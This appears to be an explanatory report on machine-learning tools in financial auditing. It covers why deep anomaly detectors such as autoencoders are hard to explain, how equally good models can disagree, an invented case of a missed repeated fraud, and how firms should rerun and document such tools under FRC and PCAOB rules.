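# Explaining errors made by opaque machine-learning audit tools and deciding who answers for them

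## Machine-learning tools in the audit and the person who signs

A financial audit is an independent examination of a company's annual accounts. At the end, the auditor signs an audit opinion, which states whether the accounts are free of material misstatement. Audit firms now do part of this work with machine-learning tools, programs that rely on patterns in data instead of rules written by a programmer. The tools flag suspicious transactions, rate risks, read contracts and draft conclusions, and some of their output is wrong. Many are also opaque, meaning that even someone who has the program, the data and the output cannot tell by inspecting them why the tool produced that output. When a tool misses a fraud and an auditor signs the opinion, the firm, its regulator and sometimes a court have to establish what went wrong and who answers for it.

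### What an auditor promises

A company's directors prepare its accounts. Investors, lenders and suppliers rely on the accounts but cannot check them, so an outside firm audits them. A misstatement is a wrong or missing figure or disclosure, whether from error or fraud. It is material if one could reasonably expect it to change the decisions of people who use the accounts. When auditors plan their work, they set a materiality threshold as a sum of money. They add misstatements together before comparing them with the threshold, because many small misstatements can distort the accounts as much as one large one.

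The opinion gives reasonable assurance, which is a high level of confidence short of certainty. The auditor gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong opinion to an acceptably low level. An auditor can therefore do everything the standards require on accounts that turn out to be wrong, or do a poor audit of accounts that are right.

Inspectors often find serious faults in audits. The International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators (IFIAR) brings together regulators from 56 jurisdictions. Its *Survey of Inspection Findings 2025* (2026) reports that 292 of the 836 listed-company audits its members inspected, or 35%, had at least one significant departure from auditing standards, up from 26% in the 2022 survey. IFIAR warns that such a finding does not necessarily mean the accounts are misstated. The Center for Audit Quality, the US audit industry's own association, reports in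 its guide *PCAOB inspection reports* that only one of the 312 audits reviewed by the US regulator, the PCAOB, in 2025 led a company to restate its accounts, though this count excludes any misstatements not yet discovered.

The signing partner leads the audit and signs the opinion. International and US standards use the term "engagement partner", and the UK term is "Responsible Individual". A clean opinion, meaning one without reservations, covers the accounts as a whole. The partner does not vouch for each transaction behind the accounts or each program the team ran.

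Those transactions appear in the ledger as journal entries, each of which debits some accounts and credits others. For instance, the entry for a £12,000 sale on credit debits the account for money that customers owe and credits revenue. Managers with access to the ledger can bypass the company's other controls by posting false entries directly, so auditors search the entries for signs of fraud, a procedure called journal entry testing. The traditional method uses fixed rules to pick out entries, such as those posted at odd hours or in certain amounts. The Canadian Public Accountability Board (CPAB, 2025) lists an unusual pair of accounts among the most common criteria, for example revenue with neither cash nor a customer's debt on the other side. Such rules catch only what their writers foresaw, and they produce a great many false alarms.

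### Training, scores and thresholds

A machine-learning model contains a large set of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts them, usually in many small steps, until the model's outputs fit a body of data. The trained model takes in an item, such as a journal entry with its date, time, poster, amount, description and accounts, and returns a score for how unusual or risky the item is. Somebody has to choose a threshold, the score at or above which the tool flags an item for a person to look at. Lowering the threshold reduces the number of missed items, which are wrong or fraudulent entries that the tool did not flag, but increases the number of false alarms.

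An anomaly detector scores how unusual an item is compared with the rest of the data. Its main attraction is that it needs no past examples of fraud, since few ledgers have their frauds marked. Kadir, Macharla Vasu and colleagues (2025), in *AuditCopilot*, tested several methods on a simulated ledger in which 50 of 5,000 groups of entries were anomalous. Rules-based tests caught all 50 but raised 942 false alarms. An Isolation Forest, a standard detector that flags items that a few random splits of the data can separate from the rest, also caught all 50, with 169 false alarms. The simulator's makers defined what counted as anomalous, so catching all 50 is weak evidence that either method would catch a fraud designed to look ordinary. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, describes a related limit in a worked example in *AI in audit* (2025). The tool in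 the example identifies only what is unusual relative to the population, so it may miss transactions that somebody consistently posts to unusual accounts. The firm therefore also runs a rules-based check for odd account combinations.

Classifiers that predict misstatement risk are trained on past cases labelled with their outcomes, such as accounts that a company later had to correct and accounts that stood. The model then estimates how likely a new account, transaction or company is to involve a misstatement. Auditors can use the estimate to decide where to put their effort, so a risky area that the model wrongly rates as low risk gets little testing. In a summary of a CPAB publication, the accounting firm KNAV lists limited testing of transactions that algorithms had rated low risk among inspectors' recurring concerns, together with poor transparency about how the ratings arise. The weak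 point is the supply of labels. Kadir and colleagues consider this kind of training infeasible at scale for journal entries because fraud labels are scarce and often unavailable. The labels that do exist come from frauds that somebody caught, so a classifier can learn only what those frauds looked like.

Auditors first used language models, neural networks that developers train on vast amounts of text to produce text, for paperwork. The trade news site Going Concern reported that when the PCAOB asked mostly larger firms about these models, the firms described using them to write first drafts of memos and search accounting and auditing guidance. Researchers have since tried them on ledgers. On Kadir and colleagues' simulated data, the best model caught 48 of the 50 anomalies with only 12 false alarms. On a real company's anonymised data, a different model, whose instructions included the Isolation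 Forest's results and summary statistics, raised 32 false alarms against the Isolation Forest's 719. Fewer false alarms save auditors' time, but the model also missed 73 of the 329 suspect items, about five times as many as the 14 the Isolation Forest missed. The labels for this second test came from existing rules-based tests, so the suspect items were those that the rules had flagged.

An agent is a system in which a language model plans and carries out several steps, often using other software. *Building a future digital audit workforce* (2026), an article hosted by the Swiss Federal Audit Office, gives the example of an agent that goes through an organisation's policies to identify its key controls, queries the computer system for journal entries that violate them, and drafts a report on the exceptions. A mistake in identifying the controls carries through to the draft.

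### How far firms use them in 2026

Published figures on adoption tend to mix machine learning with older software. In IFIAR's *Use of technology in audits* (2025), 88% of the 48 regulators that answered said they frequently saw "automated tools and techniques" in journal entry testing in 2024, and 55% of 47 said the same for risk assessment. That category includes data analytics and automation of every kind. IFIAR added that most inspections had so far found minimal use of artificial intelligence in public company audits. Inspections also lag well behind practice. About 91% of the results in IFIAR's later survey of findings concerned accounts for 2023 or 2024.

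More recent evidence suggests that audit firms are using these tools more widely, but does not measure how widely. IFIAR published another technology report in April 2026. The South African Accounting Academy's summary of it, *IFIAR* (2026), describes firms increasingly embedding artificial intelligence in their workflows, including to predict risks and to identify unusual or unauthorised transactions, and notes the danger of over-reliance on the outputs. IFIAR (2026) cautions that its observations rest on information that others shared with it and are not a comprehensive assessment of the tools or their effectiveness. In Canada, CPAB (2026) made the increased use of AI-enabled tools a theme of its annual report. A survey of more than 1,000 audit and accounting professionals put adoption at 66%, but IT Brief New Zealand's *Audit firms embed AI while tightening validation controls* (2026)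 explains that this share includes firms that have only a pilot project or a place for the technology in their strategy. Caseware, a software vendor, sponsored the research.

The largest firms say they have gone further. EY launched agents across its global audit practice on 7 April 2026 (Bramwell, *EY Rolls Out Agentic AI in Assurance Across Its Global Network*, 2026). The agents run on a platform that serves some 160,000 audits a year and processes more than 1.4 trillion lines of journal-entry data (Alkan, *Audit's not so secret agents*, 2026). They can help assign tasks, raise review notes, send requests to clients and answer questions with references to sources. Agents that gather evidence and prepare working papers are due later in 2026, and EY expects agents to support every stage of an audit by 2028. KPMG has built agents into its audit platform, Deloitte launched an agent platform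 in 2025, and PwC promises to integrate AI into the whole audit process for audits of calendar 2026. These are the firms' descriptions of their own products, and Alkan reports no error rates for any of them.

Most of the problems inspectors have recorded so far concern how people use the tools. In IFIAR's 2025 technology report, 31% of regulators had found a tool used for an unintended purpose or in an unintended way, and the most frequent findings were that auditors misread the results or did not test the outliers properly. CPAB describes audits in which the team tested only the transactions that a tool had marked as higher risk or as outliers. In one of them, the team used the tool's analysis of the recorded transactions in place of testing and performed no further audit procedures on about 98% of the company's reported revenue.

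### An invented case

A hypothetical retailer has 200,000 journal entries in its ledger for the year. Its auditor uses a deep anomaly detector, a neural network that the audit firm trains from scratch on that ledger alone. The detector gives each entry a score from 0 to 1 based on how far it departs from the ledger's patterns. It flags every entry that scores 0.50 or above, and the audit team follows up on those entries.

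During the year a manager posts 400 similar false entries of £12,000 each. They total £4.8m, which the case assumes is material for this company, but make up only 0.2% of the entries in the ledger. The detector trains on data that already includes these entries, and it flags none of them. The signing partner signs a clean opinion, and the fraud surfaces 14 months later. Investigators then closely examine one of the 400 entries and find that its score was 0.42.

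The invented tool and the one in the FRC's example both serve a listed retailer. The invented tool relies on a deep model that the firm trains anew for each company, as does one version of the FRC's tool. The invented tool is simpler in that it applies a single cut-off to a single score. The FRC's tool combines the model's score with the results of rules-based checks before it marks a transaction as high risk, and the FRC stresses how much professional judgement goes into the weights and the threshold.

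### Three questions about one error

Why the tool gave this output is a question about the model. Something in the entry's amount, hour, poster, description and accounts, combined with what the network had learned from the other entries, produced a score of 0.42 rather than 0.60. The answer would be the same if the entry were genuine, because the detector measures how unusual an entry is and cannot check whether the sale or payment behind it took place. A complete explanation of the score could therefore show that the detector worked exactly as its makers intended.

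*What caused the error?* This question is broader because it covers how £4.8m of false entries passed through an audit and into accounts with a clean opinion. The score contributed, but so did the choice of 0.50 as the threshold. A threshold of 0.40 would have flagged the examined entry and every other entry that scored between 0.40 and 0.50. The training data may also have contributed, and so may the team, if it took the absence of a flag as evidence that an entry was sound.

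The FRC's example shows that the reason for a flag can be accurate even when the error is in other entries. The tool flags some journals because their values are uncommon for entries with that description at that time of day. The team checks these values and finds them correct. It then checks similar journals that the tool did not flag and finds that they have the wrong description, although the transactions are genuine.

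Who must answer for the error depends on what professional standards, contracts and the law required of each person and firm involved, so measuring the model cannot settle it. A partner may have to answer for an opinion even if the fault lay in software that another company built. The tool may also have failed without anyone breaking a duty, since reasonable assurance allows for fraud that competent work does not uncover. Firms that promote AI agents still leave the decision to people. Paul Goodhew, who leads innovation in EY's audit business, told Alkan that audit professionals decide whether what the technology brings up is accurate, relevant and appropriate. In the invented case, the detector flagged none of the 400 entries, so the team had no flags to assess, and the inquiry has to establish what else they should have looked at.

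## Why a deep model's judgement resists explanation

The invented detector is an autoencoder, a kind of neural network that researchers have tried on ledgers since 2017. Anyone with the trained network can follow every multiplication and addition that led to the score of 0.42, but none of those steps corresponds to a reason an auditor would recognise, such as an odd posting hour or an unlikely pair of accounts.

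### How an autoencoder scores an entry

An autoencoder compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. In *Detection of Anomalies in Large-Scale Accounting Data using Deep Autoencoder Networks* (2017), Schreyer, Sattarov and colleagues trained such networks on two real ledgers. They first turned each entry into a row of zeros and ones, with one position for every value a field can take (one-hot encoding). Six fields of the first ledger became 401 positions.

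The first half of the network, the encoder f, turns an entry x into a short code f(x), in this case only three numbers. The second half, the decoder g, turns the code back into a full-length entry, g(f(x)). Training adjusts the weights, the numbers by which the network multiplies its inputs, so that the rebuilt entries come as close as possible to the originals across the whole ledger. Three numbers cannot hold every detail of 401 positions, so the network does best by capturing the patterns that most entries share. It then rebuilds ordinary entries well and entries that break the patterns badly. The raw anomaly score is the size of the rebuilding error:

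E(x) = ‖x − g(f(x))‖²

To compute it, the program subtracts the rebuilt entry from the original position by position, squares the differences and adds them up. It then rescales the errors so that the best-rebuilt entry in the ledger scores 0 and the worst scores 1:

score(x) = (E(x) − E_min) / (E_max − E_min)

Schreyer and colleagues also mixed in a measure of how common each field's value is. The invented detector uses the rebuilding error alone.

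Because of the rescaling, an entry's score depends partly on unrelated entries. Suppose the raw errors in the invented ledger run from 0.01 to 0.51, and the false entry has an error of 0.22. Its score is 0.21 / 0.50, or 0.42. If the entry with the largest error had not been in the ledger, and the next largest error was 0.36, the same network would have given the false entry a score of 0.21 / 0.35, or 0.60, and flagged it.

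### Knowledge spread over many weights

A toy autoencoder shows why nobody can point to the part that measures suspicion. Suppose each entry has only two features, the amount of a sale and the sales tax on it, scaled so that they are equal in every normal entry. One number is then enough to encode a normal entry. The encoder averages the two features, and the decoder outputs that average for both. For an amount a and a tax b, the error is (a − b)² / 2.

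The model encodes an entry with an amount of 0.8 and a tax of 0.2 as 0.5, then reconstructs both values as 0.5, which gives an error score of 0.18. Raising the tax to 0.8 reduces the error to zero. If the amount is 0.2, the same rise in tax increases the error from zero to 0.18. The tax's effect on the score therefore depends on the amount. Methods such as SHAP and LIME, which divide a score among the features, have to adopt a convention for handling this dependence.

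The code in the toy example has one unit, which holds the size of the sale. The program calculates how suspicious an entry is only at the end, when it compares the rebuilt entry with the original. The weights also have no fixed meanings, since doubling the encoder's weights and halving the decoder's leaves every score unchanged. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) gives the general result for linear autoencoders, which only multiply and add. Training determines the encoder only up to an invertible matrix, so the units of the code can be mixed in infinitely many ways that the decoder can undo, leaving the scores identical.

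The deepest network that Schreyer and colleagues built had 17 layers. Judging from the layer sizes, it had about 760,000 weights for the first ledger, and most of them take part in scoring every entry. The researchers had planted anomalies in the ledger, so they could compare the average values of the three code units for planted and regular entries. On the first unit, regular entries averaged −1.67, entries with a rare value −12.99, and entries with a rare combination of values −15.09. These averages are weak grounds for labelling the unit "suspicious", because only someone who knew which entries were planted could have found the pattern, and nothing in the training would tie it to the same unit if the firm trained the network again.

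Two years later the same group treated this as a serious defect. In *Detection of Accounting Anomalies in the Latent Space*, Schreyer, Sattarov and colleagues (2019) wrote that an auditor must be able to defend in court the choice to test one entry and ignore another. Their revised autoencoder arranges the codes into groups of similar entries, such as depreciation or payments to suppliers. An auditor can see which group an entry belongs to and how far it lies from the group's centre. This helps the auditor choose a sample, but it does not explain a particular rebuilding error.

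### Models and data that their owners keep secret

All of this assumes that the investigator has the weights. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) uses the term "black box" both for models too complicated for a person to understand and for proprietary models, whose owners control access. Its example of a proprietary model is one from an outside company that Google used in place of the US Environmental Protection Agency's air quality index during the 2018 California wildfires.

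The two sorts of opacity need different remedies. A secret model may be a short formula that anyone could understand once its owner published it, but publishing an autoencoder leaves the reader with 760,000 numbers. An audit firm that licenses a deep model from a vendor can face both problems, and what it can find out depends on how much the vendor hands over. If the firm can submit new entries, it can change one field at a time and watch the score. If it has the weights, it can also look at the rebuilt entry and see which positions came back wrong. It also needs the training data to find out which patterns the network learned to treat as ordinary, but a vendor that trained on other clients' ledgers may have promised those clients confidentiality. The invented firm is better placed if it kept the network and the data, because it trained the detector itself on a single ledger.

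### Equally good models that disagree

Even a full explanation of one network doesn't explain why the firm had that network rather than another that was just as good. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019) used the term predictive multiplicity for cases where several models perform almost equally well but make conflicting predictions about individuals. Their smallest example has 100 data points and four simple classifiers. Each classifier gets 75 points right, but any two disagree on 50, and the prediction for every point depends on which classifier is chosen. In COMPAS, a dataset about whether defendants reoffend, a model only 1% less accurate than the best one gave conflicting predictions for over 17% of people. The choice of model affected the predictions for 44%.

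Marx and colleagues also prove that two equally accurate models can disagree on a share of cases at most twice their error rate. In an audit, even a disagreement that small can include the whole fraud. Suppose the invented detector raised no false alarms and its only mistakes were the 400 missed entries out of 200,000, an error rate of 0.2%. A rival that caught all 400 but raised 400 false alarms would have the same error rate. The two would disagree on just 0.4% of the ledger, yet only the rival would catch any of the fraud.

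D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data, meaning examples set aside from training. Which model it returns can depend on the random seed, a number that sets both the network's starting weights and the order of the training data. The researchers found that models differing only in such arbitrary choices behaved differently under conditions closer to real use, in medical imaging, language processing, computer vision and predictions from health records. They distinguish underspecification from a flaw in the data, such as the ink that surgeons draw around suspect skin lesions, which a model can mistake for a sign of cancer. A flaw of that kind should show up in every model trained the same way, whereas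 underspecification makes the models differ.

Retraining the same model on the same ledger can change which entries it flags. Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Machine learning for journal entry testing*, trained an autoencoder three times on a public synthetic ledger, changing only the random seed. The 100 entries each version ranked most unusual included 19, 37 and 64 of the known anomalies. In a live audit, nobody has the labels needed to tell which version is better.

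*Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) counts the items whose scores change by at least a chosen amount from one good model to another. An increase of 0.08 would have been enough to bring the examined entry's score from 0.42 to 0.50. An explanation of the 0.42 can accurately describe the network that ran, but if training with other random seeds would have given 0.55, the explanation reflects an accident of training as much as anything in the entry.

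More recent work suggests that the problem exists but varies in severity. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that equally valid models made conflicting predictions for the same patient in several medical tasks. Models with more capacity conflicted less because they were more accurate. Combining several models and letting the group abstain on disputed cases also helped. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) concludes that the conflict may be far milder than worst-case calculations imply, since many rival models largely agree. A firm can measure how much they agree before it relies on one of them. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) recommends that providers of systems classed as high-risk under the EU's AI Act should search for equally accurate models and give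 the organisations that use the systems access to information about conflicting predictions.

### Unusual is a stand-in for fraudulent

The autoencoder's score relies on two substitutions. The rebuilding error stands in for being unusual, and being unusual stands in for being wrong.

The first can fail badly. In the toy example, a sale of 100 with a tax of 100 has an error of zero, even if no normal entry is larger than 1. Bouman and Heskes prove that every linear autoencoder has such blind spots arbitrarily far from its training data, and they found similar ones in small deep networks. They trained one network on images of the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7 and constructed an image that resembled none of them. The network rebuilt it with an error of 0.014, compared with 8.47 for the genuine digit it rebuilt best. Whether a blind spot turned up depended partly on the random seed. A low score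 can therefore mean that the network happens to rebuild a strange entry well, but these tests used images and artificial two-feature data, so they do not show how often this happens with ledgers.

The second substitution fails even when the network measures rarity correctly. Gronewald and colleagues tested detectors on the public synthetic ledger. For five of them, including the standard autoencoder, 96 to 99 of the 100 top-ranked entries were legitimate ones in rarely used accounts such as wages, rent and utilities. Fraudulent entries, meanwhile, may look common. Schreyer and colleagues noted in 2017 that entries with a single rare value tend to be errors, while fraudsters imitate regular activity, so their entries stand out, if at all, through an unusual combination of ordinary values.

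Repetition makes it even harder to treat rarity as a sign of fraud. *When Identical Rows Disagree* (2026) considers a row that occurs 500 times in a table. The table would look the same whether the row recorded 500 genuine transactions, one transaction copied by a faulty database operation, an attack that replays a payment, or separate events whose distinguishing details were lost. In 137 of the 690 public test datasets that the paper examined, at least one anomaly was identical to an example labelled normal, so no detector that uses only the row's contents could classify both correctly. The 400 similar entries in the invented case raise the same difficulty, and a network trained on repeated fraud may also learn to reconstruct it as if it were normal.

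### Which anomalies a detector finds

Most tests of these tools count how many anomalies a detector catches without separating them by type. Gronewald and colleagues counted each type separately in an evaluation published in October 2026. They took four real client ledgers, with 3,461 to 279,975 postings, from the German accounting-software company DATEV and altered 1.5% of the postings to create five types of anomaly. They also used a public ledger of 102,429 synthetic journal entries, 850 of which were anomalous in one of eight ways.

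An audit team can examine only a few entries closely, so the researchers checked only the first 100 items on each detector's list. They compared nine detectors that work without labels. These included three kinds of autoencoder; principal component analysis (PCA), which is roughly an autoencoder restricted to straight-line patterns; and a nearest-neighbour detector, which scores a posting by its distance from the fifth most similar one. The results on the client ledgers, averaged over five runs, differed sharply by type.

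| Planted anomaly | What the detectors found within 100 postings |
|---|---|
| Extreme amount or payment period | The nearest-neighbour detector found all of them on the smallest ledger and about half on the next |
| Account never used before | PCA and two of the autoencoders found all of them on the three smaller ledgers |
| Never-used account on the other side of the entry | No detector found more than 15% on any ledger |
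| Unusual pair of familiar accounts | The nearest-neighbour detector found the most on the two smallest ledgers |

On the largest ledger, PCA and the same two autoencoders each placed 98 anomalies in their top 100, but on average at least 95.8 of those were postings to never-used accounts. The researchers therefore devised a measure, fair-share type recall, that gives each anomaly type an equal share of the reviews and ignores any anomalies beyond that share. With five types and 100 reviews, each type's share is 20, so a list with 96 anomalies of one type and two of another scores (20/20 + 2/20) / 5, or 0.22. The nearest-neighbour detector found only 34 anomalies, but they covered at least two types, and it scored at least 0.28. Equal shares are a convention, and the ranking of detectors can change if an auditor gives one risk much more weight than the others.

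The contrast between the two kinds of never-used account comes from how somebody chose to encode accounts before training. Every main account had its own position in the one-hot encoding, so a new one stood out. For the account on the other side of the entry, only the 20 most frequent values had positions, and a new one appeared only as a low frequency. An investigator can check such a choice in the program's documentation without interpreting the model's weights.

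Feedback from reviewers did little to help the model find new kinds of anomaly. The researchers simulated an auditor who labelled 100 entries of the public ledger in four rounds, and the model was retrained after each round. On average, the number of anomalies found rose from 40 to 68, but the number of kinds found rose only from 2.7 to 3.0 out of eight. The labelled entries came from the top of the model's own list, so they mostly taught it more about the kinds it was already finding.

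These anomalies were planted, and real fraud may be easier or harder to find. The public ledger also came from the first author's own research group. Each never-used account in the client ledgers appeared in exactly one posting, so the autoencoders' success with these accounts is little evidence of whether they would detect a pattern that a manager repeats 400 times, as in the invented case.

### The case for models that people can read

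One response is to stop using models that need explaining. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) argued that explaining opaque models is likely to perpetuate bad practice, and that developers should build models that are interpretable from the start. In an interpretable model, the calculation that produces the score is also the explanation. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* goes further, questioning whether high-stakes decisions ever need a black box. It argues that developers should always try to build an equally accurate interpretable model, and that most never try.

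The argument depends on whether the readable model is as accurate, because a simpler method's transparency is of little use if it produces too many false alarms for the team to check. Schreyer and colleagues reported in 2017 that their deep autoencoder raised fewer false alarms than older methods. To catch all 95 anomalies planted in their first ledger, the autoencoder had to flag 167 entries, while the next best method flagged 343 and PCA flagged 17,162.

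Deep models had much less of an advantage in the 2026 evaluation. On the largest client ledger, PCA matched the two standard autoencoders at 98 anomalies in the top 100. On the other three ledgers, the plain autoencoder beat PCA by between one and seven anomalies, and the nearest-neighbour detector did better than both. Its score is also easier to check, because an auditor can look up the five most similar postings and compare them. A third autoencoder led on the public ledger, with an average of 40 anomalies in the top 100 against 17 for the nearest-neighbour detector, but its results ranged from 19 to 64 depending on the seed.

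The two detectors that are easiest to read add up how rare each field's value is, and they placed no more than eight anomalies in the top 100 on any client ledger. The strongest results on the two largest client ledgers and the public one came from LightGBM, which combines many decision trees and is hard to read. Gronewald and colleagues say this type of model remains strong on data in tables, but LightGBM was also trained on labels, which real ledgers rarely provide. The evidence therefore supports trying simpler methods first, but it does not show that a readable model will always do as well.

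Another option is to combine rules with a model. *Anomaly Detection in General Ledger Data* (Gronewald, Rombach and colleagues, 2026) describes one such design, which keeps only the entries that both flag. Every flagged entry then comes with a readable reason, the rule it broke. But the design cannot catch an entry that either method misses, so it would not have helped with the invented fraud.

The evaluation's strongest evidence for Rudin's side comes from 20 entries on the public ledger that settle an earlier transaction but refer to an unrelated one. The nearest-neighbour detector ranked the first of them 4,641st, and LightGBM, which had labels, placed none in its first 1,000. Both score rows one at a time, but the evidence is a mismatch between two entries. A simple count put all 20 in the first 1,000. It records how many of three fields (user, description and amount) differ between the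 settling entry and the one it refers to. The researchers devised the count afterwards, knowing what the anomalies looked like, so the contest was not fair. Still, the result suggests that giving a tool the right comparison can matter more than adding layers.

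## Confirming the error, reproducing it and listing its possible causes

Before investigators ask why the invented detector scored the entry at 0.42, they have to establish that the entry was false and that the detector gave it that score. A manager who admits to posting false entries may misremember which ones, and a score in a working paper may come from an earlier run than the one the team relied on. Investigators therefore compare the entry with evidence from outside the ledger, such as bank statements and delivery records. They also confirm that the entry was in the data the detector received.

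### Missed items and malfunctions

The detector failed to flag a false entry, so its output was wrong. It malfunctioned only if it did not work as its makers designed and tested it to, for instance because a faulty export dropped the posting hour or because it ran with last year's threshold. Even a detector that works as designed misses some false entries, and a firm that has tested it knows roughly what share to expect.

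Regulators accept this. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) includes an example in which a firm approves a tool for summarising board minutes without requiring perfect accuracy in tests. The FRC adds that a firm may reasonably tolerate more faulty outputs from a tool if the risk of a wrong opinion for the audit as a whole is still lower than with other procedures.

Missed items also take much longer to discover than false alarms. The team follows up every flag, so it identifies most false alarms during the audit. It does not follow up unflagged entries in this way, so a miss stays hidden until a whistleblower, a cash shortage or a later audit exposes the fraud. That took 14 months in the invented case, and some frauds are never discovered. A firm that estimated its miss rate from live audits would count every undiscovered fraud as a correct pass, so its estimate would be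 too low. Planting anomalies avoids this problem because the testers know the right answers in advance, but the planted items may not resemble real fraud.

Once a fraud has been discovered, everyone involved is prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to overrate how predictable an event was after learning its outcome. To someone who knows about the fraud, a score of 0.42 looks like a near miss. Suppose 8,000 entries in the invented ledger scored between 0.40 and 0.50, including all 400 false ones. Then 19 out of 20 entries in that range were genuine, and the team could not have told them from the false ones by score alone. Investigators can reduce the bias by working from the audit file as it stood on the day the partner signed. They can also give a mix of genuine and false entries to reviewers who do not know about the fraud and see which ones they question.

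### What a 90% catch rate predicts

The invented firm put its detector through certification, an audit firm's internal testing and approval of a tool before teams use it on audits. The testers planted one-off anomalies, each different from the rest, and the detector found 90% of them. At that rate it should miss about 40 of 400 false entries:

400 × 0.10 = 40

The tool missed all 400 entries. If each entry had an independent 10% chance of being missed, the number of misses would have a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.10 × 0.90), or 6, and would almost always fall between 22 and 58. The chance of missing all 400 would be 0.1^400, which is effectively zero. An investigator who stopped there would conclude that the tool had broken down.

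But the entries were not independent. They had the same amount and were similar in other ways, so the network gave them similar scores, which tend to fall on the same side of the threshold. If the entries were identical, the detector would either catch all 400 or miss all 400. With a 90% probability of catching them, the average number of misses would still be 40, but a detector that was working normally would have a 10% probability of missing every entry.

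Even the one-in-ten figure is not justified here, because the certification test never covered repeated fraud. This detector trains on the ledger it is checking, so 400 similar entries give the network 400 examples from which to learn that the pattern is normal, whereas a one-off anomaly gives it only one. The real chance of missing a repeated fraud could be close to 10% or close to 100%. The miss is some evidence for the higher figure. Someone who thought 10% and 100% equally likely before the miss should now favour 100% by ten to one, but that ratio depends heavily on the starting guess.

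A better test would plant groups of similar entries and count how many groups the detector catches. Planting more one-off anomalies would only make the 90% figure more precise for anomalies of that kind.

The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) gives some idea of whether a real firm's certification would have exposed this gap. The FRC examined the processes of the six largest UK audit firms, using information it collected in 2024. All six tested whether a tool worked as intended and produced reliable outputs, for example by comparing its output with the expected result or reviewing its code. Only two had certification templates that recorded a tool's limitations or restrictions on its use. The other four said they passed such information on through training and guidance where relevant. None formally measured how its tools affected audit quality, although some expected to find problems through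 other work, such as inquiries into the causes of poor audits.

Most of the firms recertified a tool only when somebody changed it, and one also required recertification at least every three years. Recertifying only after a change would not have helped in the invented case if the kind of fraud was new but the tool was the same. The firms told the FRC that AI brought risks their existing processes might not address, and they were planning changes, so their practice may have improved since.

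### Running the tool again

A rerun establishes whether the same tool gives the same answer to the same input. The investigators first freeze everything that could affect the output:

1. They copy the data extract that the tool received. A new extract will not do, because the company may have corrected its ledger since. They also record a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents, so that anyone can later check that the copy is unchanged.
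2. They save the exact model version, including the trained weights and the code that turns each entry into numbers.
3. They write down the settings, such as filters, random seeds and the threshold.
4. For a language model, they save the prompts, meaning the text that the team or the software sent to it, along with any documents the tool retrieved.
5. They run the frozen copy several times, away from the live system, and compare the number of entries processed, then the scores, then the flags.

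The invented detector has to be run on the whole extract, even if the inquiry concerns a single entry, because its rescaling makes each score depend partly on other entries.

If the rerun gives 0.42 again, the investigators have a stable result to examine. If it gives 0.55, some part of the frozen copy differs from what ran during the audit, and the investigators next need to find the difference. A wrong version or an altered extract may explain the error. A failed rerun does not show that the original score was made up.

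Vendor updates are a common obstacle to reproducing an error, because a vendor may replace a model without keeping the old one. The FRC's 2025 documentation guidance allows for third-party tools that change continuously and have no identifiable version numbers. In those cases, the FRC expects the firm to document how it makes sure the tool stays suitable, but the firm cannot use that record to rerun last year's model.

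If the firm has kept the training program but not the trained network, it has to train again, and a different random seed will produce a different network. That network may rank the entries quite differently, as Gronewald and colleagues found with their autoencoder. Using the saved weights avoids this problem, because the network then only has to score the entries again. Retraining tests are for finding out what the training data contributed.

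Errors made by language models are harder to reproduce because many models run on the vendor's computers and choose each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, but the output can vary even at the lowest setting because the vendor's computers may group requests differently and round sums slightly differently. A single rerun may therefore miss the error. If a tool makes a given mistake in 10% of runs, there is a 12% chance that 20 reruns will never show it (0.9 to the power of 20), and the team needs 29 reruns to bring that chance below 5%.

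If nobody kept the prompt, the retrieved documents or the original output, investigators who rerun the tool cannot know whether they have reproduced the event or created a new one. The same problem arises at every step an agent takes.

### Which records the firm should have

The FRC's 2025 guidance divides the records between a central store, which covers the tool in general, and the audit file, which covers its use on one audit. The guidance is not binding, and firms can judge how much detail is proportionate.

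| Where | What the FRC expects firms to document |
|---|---|
| Centrally | What the tool does and when teams should use it; how the firm chose, trained and tested the model; when the firm approved and retired each version; the training and guidance for users; how the firm made the tool explainable enough |
| On the audit file | The version of the tool and model; any settings the team changed; the data or prompts that went in; why the tool suited this audit; how the team used the output |

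The audit file may not contain everything an investigator needs. A team may leave out the tool's version number if the firm's software blocks every version except the latest approved one. Investigators then have to work out the version from the date of the run and the central version history. A team that ran the tool several times may document only the final run. A tool that only drafts working papers or answers questions about the firm's methodology may not appear in the file at all.

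The invented detector's version number identifies the program but not the weights that produced the 0.42, because the firm trains a new network for every company. An inquiry into a missed item needs the trained weights, the random seeds and the scores of unflagged entries, but the FRC's list does not specifically mention any of these.

In the US, the PCAOB's *AS 1215* sets general rules for audit documentation, with no specific requirements for models or prompts. The file must allow an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit to understand what the team did, when, with what results and on what evidence. It must also identify who did and reviewed the work, and include any information on significant issues that contradicts the final conclusions.

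A team can identify the documents it inspected by recording how it selected them, such as "all cheques over $10,000 from one month's payments journal". Anyone with the journal can rebuild that list. If the team records the selection as "all entries scoring 0.50 or above", rebuilding the list also requires the network that produced the scores.

The auditor must keep the file for seven years from the report release date, which is the date the auditor permits the company to use the audit report. The team has at most 14 days from that date to assemble the final file. After that, the team may add material but not remove any, and each addition must show its date, author and reason. A rerun made 14 months later can therefore be added to the file, but it cannot replace the original output.

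The limit used to be 45 days. The SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024) sets out the PCAOB's reasons for the change, which include faster electronic filing and less opportunity for improper alterations. The start date depends on the size of the audit firm:

- Firms that issued audit reports for more than 100 issuers (broadly, companies with publicly traded securities) in calendar 2024 must meet the 14-day limit for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2024.
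- All other registered firms must meet it for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. For a company whose year matches the calendar, the first audit affected is the one for 2026.

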